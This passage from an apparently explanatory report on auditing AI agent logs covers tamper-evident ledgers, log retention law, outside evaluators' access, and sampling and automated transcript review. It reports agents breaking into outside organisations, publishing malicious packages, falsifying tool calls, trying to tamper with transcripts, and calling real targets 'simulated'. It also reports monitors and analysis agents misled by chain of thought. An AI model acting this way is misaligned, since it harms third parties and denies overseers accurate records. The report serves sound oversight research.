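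The models were useful in other respects. Given the harness's record, they correctly identified the software fault behind a run in 74% to 91% of cases, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. But they classed 87% to 96% of the passages they cited as resting on more than the agent's own words, while a mechanical check of who wrote each passage put the share at 41% to 69%. An auditor who asks a model whether a record is well supported should therefore separately check who wrote the passages the model cites.

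### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on the computer. Dai and colleagues placed a second log writer at both points. It keeps a ledger of every request to the model, every reply, every program started and every file changed. The harness can't write to this ledger. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, and a public service timestamps the latest hash.

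Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record. The harness omitted any message that appears only in the ledger, and invented or changed any message that appears only in the record. The table shows how many false records this comparison detected and how many honest ones it wrongly flagged.

| Test | False records reported | Honest records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The falsified aider runs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
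| New records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named in advance |
| Runs with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

A harness legitimately writes some text that never passes through the second writer, such as certain error messages, so the comparison needs a list of exemptions. Dai and colleagues wrote part of this list after reading the new records used in the test. The comparison falsely flagged 1 of the 115 honest records with the full list, but 37 with only the exemptions they had named in advance. The lower figure therefore does not show how well the method would work on an unfamiliar format.

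The test with 84 honest records is stronger evidence, because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before the runs. The comparison detected all 19 invented entries, 16 of 17 changed ones and 29 of 30 omissions. It also flagged missing messages in 15 of the honest records, but those messages really were missing from SWE-agent's records. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, Dai and colleagues compared 199 honest records with ledgers from other runs, and the software flagged all 199.

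Zero false alarms in 84 records is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company with 10,000 runs a day would have 350 false alarms to investigate each day. The result for the two additional harnesses depends on a correction, because the original scoring script could not properly read one harness's database and counted only three of its eight omissions. Without the correction, the total would be 47 of 56.

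Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and asked it to write false entries that would pass the check. Some of the entries passed, but after a small repair, the check caught every attempt in a second round.

The method had fairly low overhead. Routing calls through the logging software added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds, and the ledger took up 2.8 times as much space as the records it checked. More efficient storage could shrink the ledger to nearly the size of the records. But the tests covered only five harnesses and 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, all under one operator. The ledger also had no full copy of a run's final tool output, which never goes back to the model. It recorded only whether the program that produced the output had reported success, so a fuller version would save the output too.

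### Where a second writer fails

A second record adds little if the same people control both. In the *Hearsay* experiments, the operator owned the ledger's database and could have removed its protections, so the results assume an honest operator. The model provider stored its own copies of the calls, which allowed an outside check. Dai and colleagues retrieved copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls.

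An AI developer that runs its own model on its own servers has no cloud company keeping a separate record. Its monitoring and infrastructure teams may keep separate logs, but both report to the same management, which may have a motive to leave entries out. An outside party would have to hold checkpoints of both logs or keep its own record, as a cloud company does when it bills for computing time.

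Both writers can also fail at once by accident. In one of the experiments' runs, a record with 4.5 million copies of an unusual character code crashed both programs that fed the ledger. If two logs each lose 1% of their entries, both will lose the same entry about once in 10,000 cases if the losses are unrelated, but once in 100 if a single outage causes them all. It therefore helps to keep the logs on separate storage and write them with different software.

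Two intact records can also contain the same false information if they draw on the same source. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed failed test results into passes before they reached either the model or the harness's log. The ledger's copy of the model traffic therefore contained the false result too. The other half of the ledger exposed the change because it had recorded the test program's failure from the operating system. It caught all 11 runs in which the harness changed a result and raised no false alarms on 14 ordinary runs. A second writer is therefore most useful when it records the effect of an action directly rather than copying a report of it.

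Comparing two logs cannot reveal an action that bypassed both systems that write them. In the fictional developer's July figures, the network gateway's log revealed 30 runs that were missing from the scheduler's list, but a run on a machine connected to neither system would have gone undetected. The defence is to close every route that bypasses the logging systems. In the 84 runs with rules fixed beforehand, the agents could reach the outside world only through the logging software, and no other connection succeeded.

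Human decisions are harder to capture this way. If a committee waives a test in a phone call, there may be no record of the decision. The deployment software can act as the second writer, since every release has to pass through it. If it blocks any model without a recorded evaluation or waiver, the committee has to record the waiver before release.

A second writer also creates another copy of material that may be confidential. Zhao proposes that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs. In the email case, the gateway could store the recipient, the attachment's hash, the delivery time and the sending program, but not the text of the email.

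## How long to keep logs and who may read them

A second writer's log can reveal a missing email only if the log still exists when someone looks for the email and that person is allowed to read it. Some companies must legally keep logs for a minimum period, but privacy rules and customer contracts give them reasons to delete records early. Outsiders rarely have a legal right to read the logs, so their access mostly depends on what the developer agrees to.

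### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

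The duty covers only logs under the company's control. If a hospital runs a system on its own servers, the supplier may have no logs to keep, and the duty falls on the hospital.

Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties. From 2 December 2027, they will apply to the systems listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. From 2 August 2028, they will also apply to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

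Article 12 prescribes log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on camera against a database. Logs from these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the logs only have to support three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and helping deployers monitor its operation. The provider decides which events matter for these purposes.

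Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves providers to decide much of what to log. In a non-binding guide, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, tells them to go through their measures against risk one by one, decide whether each needs a record as evidence, and document the decision. For a system that delivers insulin, it suggests recording every dose with the patient's glucose level before and after, details that Article 12 doesn't mention.

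Article 12 also does not require hash chains, signatures or a second writer, so a log that an administrator can edit could satisfy its wording. Many agents are not legally high-risk systems. A coding agent that an AI developer uses internally will usually fall outside the article, even if it could do serious damage. National authorities can ask a provider for the logs of a high-risk system, but the Act gives customers and independent researchers no general right to read them.

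### Rules for frontier developers

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet them. The code asks developers of the most capable models to document each model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and its safeguards, and to keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model enters the EU market. It also asks them to track the main decisions in their risk assessments and to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years. An auditor could therefore expect records of individual evaluations, decisions and incidents, but not of every agent run.

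Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers, and these rely more on published documents:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Only the incident reports, normally due within 15 days, concern single cases. A developer that redacts a published document has to keep the unredacted information for five years.
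- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests, detailed enough for others to repeat them, until five years after a model's retirement. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, with published frameworks and incident reports due within 72 hours, and appear to have dropped the duty to keep test records.
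- Illinois's SB 315 builds on the same kind of published framework and adds annual audits from 2028. These give developers a practical reason to keep per-instance records, since an auditor with only the framework could not tell whether anyone followed it. But a developer that logs little may still leave its auditor with many undecidable claims.

California's SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. To prove a violation, the state would need evidence of what happened in particular cases, but the law doesn't require developers to log their agents' runs.

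### The conflict with privacy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and allows companies to keep it only as long as that purpose requires. An email agent's log contains the names and messages of people who may never have heard of the agent. The possibility that someone will want to check the log one day is a weak purpose for keeping this data. Checking an auditable claim is a better purpose because it is clear from the claim which records are needed. The company can then explain why it keeps the recipient's address for a year and doesn't need the rest of the message.

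Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the AI provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's outputs after answering a request. The provider can still run a monitor while it processes the request and keep the monitor's result. But if the monitor turns out to have been faulty, the provider can't go back and read what it missed, and the customer may have the only copy.

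A US court can order a company to keep logs it has promised to delete when an outside party wants them as evidence. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

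The order didn't cover business customers with zero-retention contracts, whose traffic left no stored logs. In October 2025, the court approved an agreement that, with a few exceptions, ended OpenAI's duty to save new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, and the parties then disputed who could read them. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

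The case showed that a court order can override a promise to users to delete their logs. Developers therefore need a procedure in their retention schedules for legal holds, which suspend deletion. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company in such a lawsuit has to preserve relevant logs even if they are due for deletion.

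### Deleting text while keeping evidence

Companies can reduce the conflict by keeping content for a short time and metadata for longer. An auditor could still check the claim in Zhao's email case and the fictional developer's screening claim after the company has deleted the text, because neither check requires reading a message. An auditor would need the text to judge whether the monitor failed to raise an alert when it should have.

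Deletion can interfere with the protections against tampering. If an email's text is part of a hash-chained entry, deleting the text changes the entry, and the chain no longer verifies. If the company instead stores the text elsewhere and puts only its hash in the entry, it can delete the text after 30 days without breaking the chain.

The same technique works for redaction. The company replaces a name with its hash, and someone with permission to see the original can confirm that nobody swapped the name. But a plain hash hides a short value poorly. If the redacted name belongs to one of 50,000 customers, anyone with the customer list can hash every name in well under a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the software adds a long random number to the name before hashing and stores that number separately. An auditor who needs to check the name receives both the name and the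 number. Even then, the GDPR generally treats the hash as personal data while the company can link it to a person.

Access can also have tiers. Most auditors would see only metadata, and opening a transcript would require a stated reason and a second person's approval. AESIA recommends recording who opened a log, with what level of permission, from where and when. It also suggests giving readers a copy to protect the original.

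AESIA wants companies to authorise and document every deletion. This would help in cases like the lost authorisation log in Zhao's state D. If an entry shows that the company deleted a file on schedule, under a rule that predates the dispute, a reader can tell the planned deletion from an accident or a cover-up.

### Setting the period from detection delay

The AI Act's six-month legal minimum may be too short to find out what went wrong. If an agent sends an email without approval on 10 January and an employee discovers the missing approval on 10 September, a company that keeps its logs for six months would have deleted the record on 10 July.

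Delays this long do occur. The fourth incident in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations dates from January 2026, and the company found it in August, more than six months later. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, which was possible only because it had kept them.

A retention period should cover the longest detection delay after which the company still wants to be able to investigate, plus the time it takes to place a hold. The length of the investigation doesn't matter, because the hold stops deletion. For regular audits, the retention period should last until the audit ends. If an auditor examines a calendar year and works from February to the end of April of the next year, the oldest records will be 16 months old when the audit ends. A company that keeps logs for only 12 months would delete evidence during the audit.

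Past cases can help a company decide how long to keep logs, but they tend to make the delay before discovery look too short. Suppose there are 20 gaps, of which 17 come to light within six months, two more within a year and one after 14 months. A company that keeps logs for six months can examine the first 17 but may never confirm the other three, so it could conclude from its own statistics that six months is enough for every case.

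One possible schedule for the fictional developer looks like this:

| Record | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of customers' conversations | 30 days, unless there is an alert or a hold | It contains the most personal data |
| Full transcripts of internal runs and evaluations | 24 months | Covers an annual audit and late discoveries |
| Run lists, connection logs, monitor results and decisions on alerts | 3 years | They settle the screening and alert claims without the text |
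| Evaluation results, approvals and waivers | 10 years after release | Matches the Code of Practice |
| Checkpoints and records of deletions | Indefinitely | They are small and contain no text |

Under the 30-day limit in the first row, if a customer's conversation raises no alert and the harm appears in the eighth month, the developer can show that the monitor ran but not what it missed. For a high-risk system in the EU, 30 days may also be too short because any text that belongs to the required logs must normally be kept for six months.

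### METR's investigations of incidents

Keeping logs longer doesn't help investigators who can't read them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three researchers from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate. According to the Indian Express, the researchers could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices. OpenAI first invited them for two days, starting on 29 July, and then asked them back twice, for a total of six days.

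Reading on site keeps sensitive logs from leaving the building, but it limits the time reviewers have to read them. OpenAI shared more than 1,000 transcripts, many of them extremely long. If all three researchers had worked from nine in the morning until ten at night on all six days, they would have had about 14 minutes per transcript. They used AI models for much of the reading. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, said that their view of the incident changed substantially over the six days, and that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day.

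OpenAI also limited the detailed investigation to part of the agents' activity in the week of the breach, although the wider incident lasted two months. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, objected that this arguably left out the most important part, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's technical report covered the whole two months in less depth, so outsiders have only the company's account for most of that period. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers and supported publishing their findings, which it had no legal duty to do.

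Anthropic's agreement with METR on its own four incidents is broader. METR may read transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred, which lets it look for incidents that Anthropic's own searches missed. Employees may also share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

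### Embedded evaluators

Investigations like these begin after something has gone wrong. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of employees. An evaluator already working there can read records before the company deletes them. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, welcomed the promises in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

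On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The six team members have company laptops, desks and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, usually, the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their reports and may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it may say so publicly.

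These terms are strong for checking how Anthropic tests and monitors its models internally. They are weaker for checking rules about customers' conversations, because they exclude customer data and METR would have to rely on metadata or on what Anthropic tells it.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for evaluators. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

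For a separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence for them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that the study had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so its redaction terms are not evidence of how the October agreement will work.

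OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire. They receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro. Each assessor has its own terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests, starting in early December, and says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

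Critics focused on the limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Slack messages may contain the only record of an informal decision.

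Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

The rules on publication make access to logs especially important. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says the monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can confirm the outage itself if it can read the monitor's status log. Without the log, it depends on OpenAI's attestation, although it may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest.

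Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, so someone outside the management will see them. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers the four assessors good choices and thinks the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the September 2026 White House accord on AI. But he concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised.

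Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. In the meantime, Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

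## Reading large logs: sampling, search and automated review

An auditor allowed to read every transcript will rarely have time to do so. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations. At one hour each, one person would need about 70 working years to read them. An hour is short, since the runs that turned out to matter each contained roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model.

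An auditor can check some rules without reading the log. If the log has a timestamp for each alert and each decision, a short query can check whether every alert received a decision within the 24-hour deadline. Rules that depend on meaning, such as whether an agent knowingly worked around a block, require reading. The auditor can read a random sample, concentrate on the runs that seem riskiest, or have software scan everything.

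### How many runs to read

Suppose a share *p* of all runs contains a certain fault. A randomly chosen run is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such runs are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty run is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs, a sample of 1,000 runs has a 9.5% chance of including it. A sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance, and it takes about 30,000 to reach 95%. A company with 10,000 runs a day would have to read three days of runs to be fairly sure of seeing the fault at least once.

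If the sample contains no faulty runs, the same formula gives an upper limit on how common the fault is. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, an auditor can be 95% confident that the fault affects no more than about 0.1% of runs, which could still be up to about 300 a month at a company with 300,000 monthly runs.

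A sample with no failures can support a claim that failures are rare, but not that they never happen. Suppose a developer promises that at least 99% of decisions on alerts give a reason that fits the alert. If 300 randomly chosen decisions all do, that is reasonable evidence for the promise.

The rule of three assumes that the auditor chose the runs at random and would have recognised the fault in any of them. In August 2026, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. A reader needs to know how many runs were scanned and what share of attacks the scan would have caught to turn such a result into an upper limit on the rate of attacks.

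### Sampling where the risk is

An auditor can improve the odds of finding a fault by reading more of the runs where one seems likely. For example, an auditor might have time to read 1,000 runs out of 100,000, of which 2,000 could reach the internet. If ten runs contain unauthorised access, eight of them among those 2,000, a simple random sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of the ten. Reading 800 of the runs with internet access and 200 of the others raises the chance to 98%.

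The benefit of risk-weighted sampling depends on guessing correctly where the risk lies. If all ten faulty runs had been among the 98,000 that supposedly had no internet access, the risk-weighted sample would have had only a 2% chance of including one, and the simple random sample would have done better. It is therefore worth also reviewing some runs that nobody suspects.

Risk-weighted results also need correcting before anyone quotes a rate. If the auditor finds three faulty runs, all among the 800, the raw rate is 0.3%. But the auditor read 40% of the runs with internet access, so each faulty run found represents 2.5. The best estimate is therefore 7.5 faulty runs in 100,000, or 0.0075%, which is one-fortieth of the raw rate.

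Anthropic used this kind of weighting to estimate how often its models, during training, justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying the environment was only simulated. It graded samples from particular families of tasks and weighted the results by the number of training episodes in each family. For Claude Mythos 5, the overall rate was about 0.025%, so a simple random sample would have needed about 12,000 episodes for a 95% chance of including at least one example. In certain tasks that involved operating a computer or website, the rate late in training was about 0.14%, so about 2,100 episodes would have been enough.

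Whatever the sampling method, the auditor should draw the sample only after an outside party holds a checkpoint of the log. A developer that knows in advance which runs the auditor will read could alter only those records.

### Anthropic's searches in 2026

Anthropic's search for unauthorised access shows how these methods compare on a real problem. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the search began. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began to review its own evaluation transcripts on Thursday 23 July. It stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. The following Monday, it notified its evaluation partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations.

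In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, whose name matched that of the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and in the last, an internal research model broke into a company's application. By the time of the announcement on 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so waiting for victims to complain would have been a poor substitute for reading the logs.

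In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the July search had missed. It then ran a much wider scan. A first pass searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed whatever that pass flagged.

| Search | Transcripts | How Anthropic chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 | An AI agent's search for cybersecurity evaluations with possible internet access | Six runs in three incidents |
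| August | A set missed in July | Staff noticed it while assembling files for METR | One more run, the fourth incident |
| Wider scan, reported on 9 September | About 481 million, of which the first pass flagged 9.2 million | All transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, plus many other evaluations, training runs and subagent logs | The same four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity |

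The last result, as worded, does not show how many milder cases the scan found. It also provides little evidence about harm an agent might do inside a closed environment, because the first pass selected for signs of internet access.

A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six affected runs. An auditor who found none in that sample could correctly have reported that fewer than 0.3% of runs were affected (the true figure was about 0.004%), but would have missed all three break-ins. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six, the auditor would have had to read about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total. If an incident consists of a single run, the chance of finding it equals the share of runs the auditor reads.

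Scanning every run can produce too many false alarms to review quickly. A reader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs would have raised about 1,400 false alarms in the July set. Even if it also caught all six affected runs, only about one flag in 236 would have been correct. At 15 minutes per flag, one person would have needed almost nine weeks to sort them, which was too long if Anthropic wanted to warn the victims quickly.

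### Missing transcripts and misread ones

Anthropic's July list of transcripts left out the fourth incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a similar limit in its investigation of the OpenAI incident. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple text search for the address of the message board the agents used. A set chosen for signs of intrusion can show how attackers behaved, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many agents saw the board and stayed out of the attack.

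Anthropic made a separate mistake with transcripts it did have. In July, it wrote that Mythos 5 had believed the internet it reached was part of a simulation, and that all three incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Its evidence was the model's chain of thought, in which the model repeatedly called the environment simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based solely on what the model said.

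Anthropic showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 transcript, on its own, to separate copies of the same model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79% of the results as real. In the original chain of thought, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the result as part of the simulation, and in the rest it ignored the question. The model could evidently recognise the evidence when shown it in isolation, but it interpreted the same evidence differently during the task.

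The July announcement had quoted a passage in which the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". So the investigators had found the right transcript and an important passage in it, but accepted the explanation that followed it.

Anthropic also edited the evidence shown to the model and reran it from points in the transcript. In reruns that started shortly before the model committed to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and not a replica, stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. This suggests that the model's stated belief did not drive its actions.

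Besides the text of a log, such experiments require the exact model version and everything the model had read up to that point. They are imperfect because a rerun begins after the model has already taken many questionable steps, and the model may continue simply because it has started. Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to follow-up questions more than these reruns, mainly because researchers have less experience interpreting reruns. That ranking seems open to dispute given what happened in July.

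### A cheap filter and a careful reader

METR used about $400,000 worth of model credits to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 per transcript. Those transcripts were unusually long, and the credits also covered experiments, but at that price reviewing the 141,006 evaluation runs would have cost over $40 million. A company therefore needs a cheap filter to discard most of the material before a careful reader looks at the rest. In Anthropic's widest scan, the filter kept 1.9% of the transcripts for further review.

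This arrangement lowers recall, the share of true cases that a search finds. If there are 100 true cases and the filter has a recall of 0.9, it passes on 90. If the reader recognises 0.8 of those, it reports 72. The recall of the whole search is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, lower than that of either part. The reader's recall has to be measured on cases that got through the filter, because these may be easier or harder to recognise than the others.

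Overall recall also depends on how many of the affected runs are in the list of transcripts under review. The July list contained six of the seven affected runs that Anthropic now knows about, or about 86%. If a filter and a reader with a combined recall of 0.72 had gone through a list like that, overall recall would have been about 0.62.

Imperfect recall also raises the upper limit given by the rule of three. If a reader recognises 72% of faulty runs and finds none in 3,000 runs, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 0.14% instead of 0.1%.

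The filter should pass too many transcripts rather than too few, because the careful reader can still reject a false alarm, but no later step can recover a transcript the filter discards. But if the reader wrongly flagged 1% of 9.2 million transcripts, people would have 92,000 false alarms to check. At that scale, either the reader must be far more precise or the company has to add another round of review.

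### Estimating what a search missed

A search's recall, the share of violations it finds, is unknown until someone tests it. Staff can test it by planting cases, as they would to test a monitor. If they secretly add 50 transcripts with violations and the search finds 36, its estimated recall is 72%. If it also finds 18 real violations, the likely total is 18 / 0.72 = 25, which means about seven are still undiscovered. With only 50 planted cases, however, the recall could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%, so the total might be between 22 and 31. Chance variation in the number of real violations found would widen that range further.

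Known incidents can serve the same purpose. Anthropic's wide scan found all four incidents the company already knew about. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. People who design a scan after an incident also tend to look for features of that incident, so the known cases are probably easier to find than unknown ones.

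Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts is a good way to find a badly broken filter, such as one that skips every transcript in a certain file format. When the number of discarded transcripts is huge, though, a sample can rarely show that the filter missed only a few cases. Anthropic's filter discarded about 472 million transcripts. If reviewers read 3,000 of these and found nothing, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 470,000 missed cases.

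Two independent reviews of the same transcripts can provide an estimate of how many violations were missed, without planting any. Suppose one team finds 20 violations, another finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, so its recall is about 60%. If its 15 violations are about 60% of the total, there are about 25 in all. Together the teams found 23, so both missed about two. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

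The calculation gives too low a total if both reviews tend to miss the same violations. If another ten runs contain such persuasive reasoning that neither team sees a violation, the true total is 35, but the estimate remains 25. Two copies of one AI model with the same prompt are likely to miss the same violations. A better pairing is a model that reads transcripts and a search of network logs, or at least two models from different developers.

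METR used the message board as a second record to check for missing data. Its researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts also lacked some of their agent's activity, partly because resets had erased it, so METR estimated that it could read a bit over 90% of the activity.

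### How AI readers go wrong

METR's researchers gave most of the reading to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed many further agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers tried to check it by hand, but found both the transcripts and the analysis hard to interpret, and had to rely substantially on the agents.

Some of the errors were basic. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The systematic search behind METR's 7% figure for falsified tool calls missed several cases the researchers knew about from other work, so the true share is probably higher. Estimates also depended on definitions. Under a narrow reading of the question, at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier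 estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

The analysis agents also often took the side of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private software repository and given it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent review the case, and that agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

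GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR did not notice its analysis agents lying, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. It judged that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that an investigation of this size would have been impossible in six days without AI.

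Anthropic measured a similar effect in one of its own monitors, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 that reviews transcripts afterwards. On the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the chain of thought led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the user's turns, the tool calls and the results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

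Removing the chain of thought can also make the monitor miss harmful actions, though. The same monitor caught the internal research model's break-in, but probably only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. The tool calls and results alone did not trigger a flag. To catch both kinds of case, a company could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and accept the extra cost and false alarms. Both runs would still depend on an accurate record, and readers often fail to notice when someone has altered one.

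### Testing the reader before trusting it

Several open tools now support this work. Inspect Scout runs "scanners" over transcripts. Each scanner asks a language model one question, such as whether the agent refused the task. Docent, from Transluce, provides AI assistants that help people explore transcripts interactively. *Transect* (2026) builds on Inspect Scout and shows the results of several scanners on one timeline, which is useful when a single run lasts hours. *Transect* also cautions that organising the evidence within a run does not make up for having too few runs.

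Researchers have used language models to find behaviour that test scores concealed. In 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for comparing AI agents, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used models to help inspect the logs. This inspection found agents that searched online for the benchmark instead of solving the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also reported agents that looked up published solutions to hacking exercises. These findings show that the behaviour occurs, but estimating how often also requires knowing the log reviewer's error rates.

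*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that those error rates vary a great deal. The researchers used stratified random sampling, drawing separately from different groups of transcripts, and compared people's grades for the sample with those of AI scanners. They corrected the results for the uneven sampling and measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that is zero when two graders agree no more than chance would predict and that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

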